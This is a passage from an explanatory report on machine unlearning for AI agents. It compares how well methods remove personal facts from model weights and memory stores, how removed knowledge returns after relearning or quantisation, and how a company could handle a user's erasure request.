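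Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, compared three of these methods using TOFU, a 2024 collection of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. With Llama 3.1 8B, NPO reduced the score on the authors to forget from 49.8 to 27.0 out of 100, but the score on the other authors also fell, from 50.2 to 34.4. Gradient difference reduced the score on the other authors only to 48.7, but it reduced the score on the authors to forget only to 43.5.

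Before using any of these methods, an engineer has to know what to remove. Staufer proposes a test for whether a model has linked a person with a fact. It takes a sentence such as "Helen sees a cardiologist", swaps in false alternatives such as "a dentist", and checks which version the model assigns the highest probability, after correcting for how common each one is in general. In tests on 200 people and 15 models, larger models had memorised more, and models had memorised more about people with a greater presence on the web. The test can suggest that a model has memorised a fact about Helen, but someone must first think of the fact to test.

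### How often removed knowledge comes back

A model can fail to answer a direct question and still answer an indirect one. An unlearned model might no longer state the actor Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is in. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models with seven kinds of question. They measured forgetting as

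1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before)

so a fall from 90% to 18% counts as 80% forgotten. With a recent method called PALU, Qwen3-14B forgot 80% on direct questions. On questions that required it to reason backwards from a false consequence, it forgot nothing and did very slightly better than before. Another method, which subtracts weight changes, scored 63.5% with Llama 3.1 8B on questions that linked facts in a chain, but only 27.6% on backward ones.

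Other tests alter the model itself. Quantisation rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory, and it can accidentally reverse unlearning. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that rounding increased the retention of supposedly forgotten knowledge up to fourfold.

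Later results are mixed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its own method on MUSE, a 2024 benchmark made from news articles and Harry Potter books. After 4-bit rounding, the model recovered some knowledge of the news but lost more of its knowledge of the books. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that rounding, hostile prompts and a few examples in the prompt restored none of the unlearned knowledge in Yi-6B, but brief further training restored almost all of it.

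Further training, or relearning, is informative only if it doesn't teach the model the answers again. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, therefore keeps the retraining material separate from the test questions. Its quantisation test also checks whether unrelated answers improved by a similar amount, which would suggest a general change in the model rather than the return of particular knowledge.

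*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows why that check is necessary. Across four models, 16 unlearned versions regained more than five percentage points of accuracy on the removed knowledge after relearning. One version of Zephyr-7B regained 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, because unlearning had badly damaged the model's general ability and relearning partly restored it. Two other methods had reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the removed knowledge almost to the level of guessing, and the versions they produced regained the most accuracy.

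*RepSelect* (2026) reports a more robust method. Neither rounding nor relearning on 282 documents that lacked the target material raised the probability of the removed answers by more than 0.1 points. Training on material closer to the target was at least as strong an attack, so the 0.1-point limit does not apply to an attacker who has such material.

| Attack | Model or material | After unlearning | After the attack |
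|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning (*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*) | Yi-6B, which scored 78.9 originally | 0.0 | 78.2 |
| 4-bit rounding (*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*) | Yi-6B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit rounding (*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*) | Knowledge of news | 19.4 | 28.8 |
| 4-bit rounding (*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*) | Knowledge of books | 30.9 | 25.5 |
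| Relearning (*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*) | Zephyr-7B, method that disturbs representations | Near chance | 27.8 points higher |
| Rounding or relearning on other documents (*RepSelect*) | Llama 3.1 8B | Not comparable | At most 0.1 points higher |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be averaged into one recovery rate. They show that a low score on direct questions is poor evidence of removal. A method can withstand one attack and fail against another, and a method that withstands every known attack may still fail against a better one.

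### Obligation and technique

Mandatory erasure, unlike discretionary deletion, has to be carried out. Machine unlearning is a technique that a company may use because a law requires it or by choice, for instance to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

| | Discretionary deletion | Mandatory erasure | Machine unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Any user, operator or agent with permission | The law, through a valid request, a retention limit or an order | Whoever controls the model, by choice or under a duty |
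| What changes | The records that the control covers | All the data that the duty covers, wherever they are | The model's weights |
| What counts as success | The chosen records are gone and, ideally, so is everything derived from them | The company no longer holds the data and can prove it | The model behaves like one trained without the data |
| How people check | Search the store and question the agent | Examine the company's evidence and systems | Compare with a retrained model, ask indirect questions, try rounding and relearning |
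| Cost | Small for one record, larger if summaries need rebuilding | The cost of the techniques needed, plus identity checks and proof | From a short training run to full retraining |
| Typical failure | A summary or extracted fact survives | The company misses a copy or relies on a delete button that covers too little | The knowledge returns, or the model loses other abilities |

The same legal duty can therefore require different work. If the travel company never trained on Helen's messages, it only has to delete them from its store. If a model learned about her from a public web page and no agent has a record of her, the request concerns only the model. If the company both stored her message and trained on it, a valid request may require changes to the store and the model. Regulators disagree about whether weights contain personal data, so the extent of the duty to change a model is less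 certain than the duty to delete from a store.

### When memories enter the weights

Stored memories stay separate from the model only as long as the company doesn't train on them. Suppose it trains on stored conversations on 1 April and Helen deletes her March message on 10 May. Deleting the message and everything the agent wrote from it doesn't change the April weights. If she had deleted it in March, the company could have kept it out of training, provided it also left out the weekly summary.

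To know which requests affect a model, the company would need to extend its provenance graph with arrows from each training record to every model version trained on it and to any later model that learned from that version's answers. The company could then use the graph to identify which models to examine, but not where in the weights the message had an effect.

Unlearning is harder when an agent keeps learning in its weights. Suppose an agent updates its weights every night for 200 nights, and Helen's message enters the training data on the 60th. Every later update starts from weights that the message influenced. To remove it exactly, engineers would have to restore the weights from night 59 and repeat 141 updates without it. They could do this only if the company had kept the old weights and all the later training data, including data that other customers may since have asked it to erase.

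Facts can also move in both directions between the memory store and the model. If the company clears every record of Helen's appointment but keeps the model it trained in April, the model may mention in June that she sees a cardiologist, and the software may store that reply as a new episode. The next training run may then use the reply. Wang and colleagues call this loop "backflow". Unlearning alone doesn't stop it if the store still contains the fact, because retrieval puts the fact back into the prompt.

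Unlearning can create a false memory. Lin and colleagues found that their unlearned models made up answers about the removed facts instead of declining to answer. An agent that had unlearned Helen's cardiology appointment might say she had seen a dermatologist, and then save that claim to its memory.

### Finding out where a surviving answer comes from

When an agent still gives a deleted fact, someone has to find out whether the fact came from the model's weights or the memory store. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, do this by switching retrieval on and off. They studied a small model trained to look facts up in a database and keep as few as possible in its weights.

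Each fact in the database has three parts, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." The researchers asked about a fact under three conditions: with the full database, after deleting the fact with retrieval still on, and after deleting it with retrieval off. They deleted every version that used another name for the same subject or relation. For each fact *f*, they then recorded

- *L*(*f*) = 1 if the model was right with retrieval off, which points to the weights
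- *R*(*f*) = 1 if it was right only with retrieval on, which points to the database

and 0 otherwise.

Across 12,228 tests, the weights supplied the deleted answer in 0.11%, or about 13 cases. The share of correct answers from either source after deletion depended on what else the database contained:

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, from either source |
|---|---|---|
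| The one released with the model | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain entry for each fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar facts with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Other facts that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the last kind of database, an entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government could survive the deletion. Retrieval found it, and the model gave the deleted capital. The system had answered about a third of these questions before the deletion and still answered 13.6% afterward, so it kept roughly two fifths of its success.

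The method is more widely useful than the figures. The model had only 382 million parameters and an unusual design, so little can be inferred from its nearly empty weights about ordinary language models, which hold many facts. The travel company could run the same comparison on its own agent. If the agent could still give details of Helen's appointment with retrieval off and a fresh prompt, the company would have to examine the model. If it could do so only with retrieval on, engineers could search the retrieved records for the source.

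### Removing a fact from both places

Wang and colleagues developed a system that deletes unwanted records from the memory store before it changes the model's weights. It uses a provenance graph to trace these records and delete any derived records that have no other source. It then trains the model to respond to questions about the deleted information as a model with random weights would, which makes it uncertain rather than confidently wrong. Deleting the records first prevents retrieval from feeding the information back into the model during this training.

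The system was tested on medical exam questions, using an 8-billion-parameter medical model with an external memory. After 100 questions were removed, the memory's accuracy on them fell from 78% to 14%, while its accuracy on other questions rose slightly, from 54% to 56%. A second test, of the whole system, measured how well the model's confidence could be used to tell whether a question had been in its training data. Random guessing between a question from the training data and one from outside it would be right half the time.

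| What the system changes | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on unseen test questions | Training questions correctly picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 63.7% |
| The store only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 62.1% |
| The weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 55.2% |

Changing both the weights and the memory store gave the best result on every measure. But changing the weights accounted for nearly all the fall in accuracy on the forgotten questions. Clearing the store lowered accuracy by a further 1.3 points, which is no larger than the variation between runs. The clearer benefit of changing both was that it became harder to tell which questions had been used in training.

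Lower accuracy is also a doubtful goal here. A model that had never seen the forgotten questions should answer them about as accurately as other unseen questions, or roughly 90% of the time. Accuracy on the forgotten questions was 73%, so the system seems to have made the model worse at them instead of restoring the accuracy it would have had without seeing them. That may be acceptable for hiding a secret, but it isn't exact unlearning. The paper also gives identical results for its method after removing 100 and 1,000 questions from a second exam collection, so at least one of those results needs checking.

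Another weakness is that the system keeps derived records, such as summaries, that also draw on other sources. It marks some of them as outdated, but Helen's weekly summary could still mention the hospital visit unless someone rewrites it.

Lin and colleagues' results show that testing the model alone can mislead. With Qwen3-8B, KL minimisation left the lowest score on the forgotten authors, 16.8. Adding a memory store raised it to 30.1, and adding web search as well raised it to 36.9, the highest of the three methods. The researchers conclude that memory restored access to the forgotten facts, but they also note that neither the memory nor the search tool contained any record of the forgotten authors. If the note is right, the agent can't have looked the facts up. The memory also raised the score on the other authors from 19.1 to 48.8, so it may just have helped a damaged model write answers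 with more of the right words.

The search tool caused the opposite problem. With search, one version of Qwen3-8B scored only 4.1 on the authors it was meant to forget, but it left 58% of the questions blank. A company that looked only at the score would have mistaken this failure to answer for forgetting.

No existing removal guarantee covers the whole agent. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, extending certified removal to connected summaries, search indices, skills, backups and weights is an open problem.

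### Whether a detachable store is safer

DeChant recommends a memory store that people can separate from the model, partly because he considers unlearning unreliable. The evidence since 2025 supports his view of unlearning. Some methods now withstand particular attacks, but for large language models, only retraining without the data reliably achieves exact unlearning.

Deleting information from a store doesn't guarantee that it is gone. Saleh and colleagues' main agent still revealed most of the deleted codes from summaries. A company that deletes only raw messages could easily leave more information behind than one that uses a careful unlearning method.

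The stronger argument for a detachable store is that engineers can find and repair its failures. They can identify the summary that still mentions the hospital and rebuild it without touching Helen's other records. Nobody can identify which of a model's weights hold her appointment, and each attempt to suppress it may damage something else. DeChant's design is therefore safer if the software records the sources of each memory from the start. Without those records, a separate store is easier to inspect than a model, but erasing a memory from it may be no more reliable.

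The company would also have to keep the store separate in practice by not training a shared model on memories that users can delete. If it wants to train the agent on Helen's conversations, it could train a small add-on for her alone and leave the shared model unchanged. Staufer describes similar unlearning methods, which train extra modules that engineers can later remove. Deleting Helen's add-on would remove everything it had learned from her. To remove only the March message, the company could train a new add-on from her other conversations, which would take far less computation than retraining the shared model.
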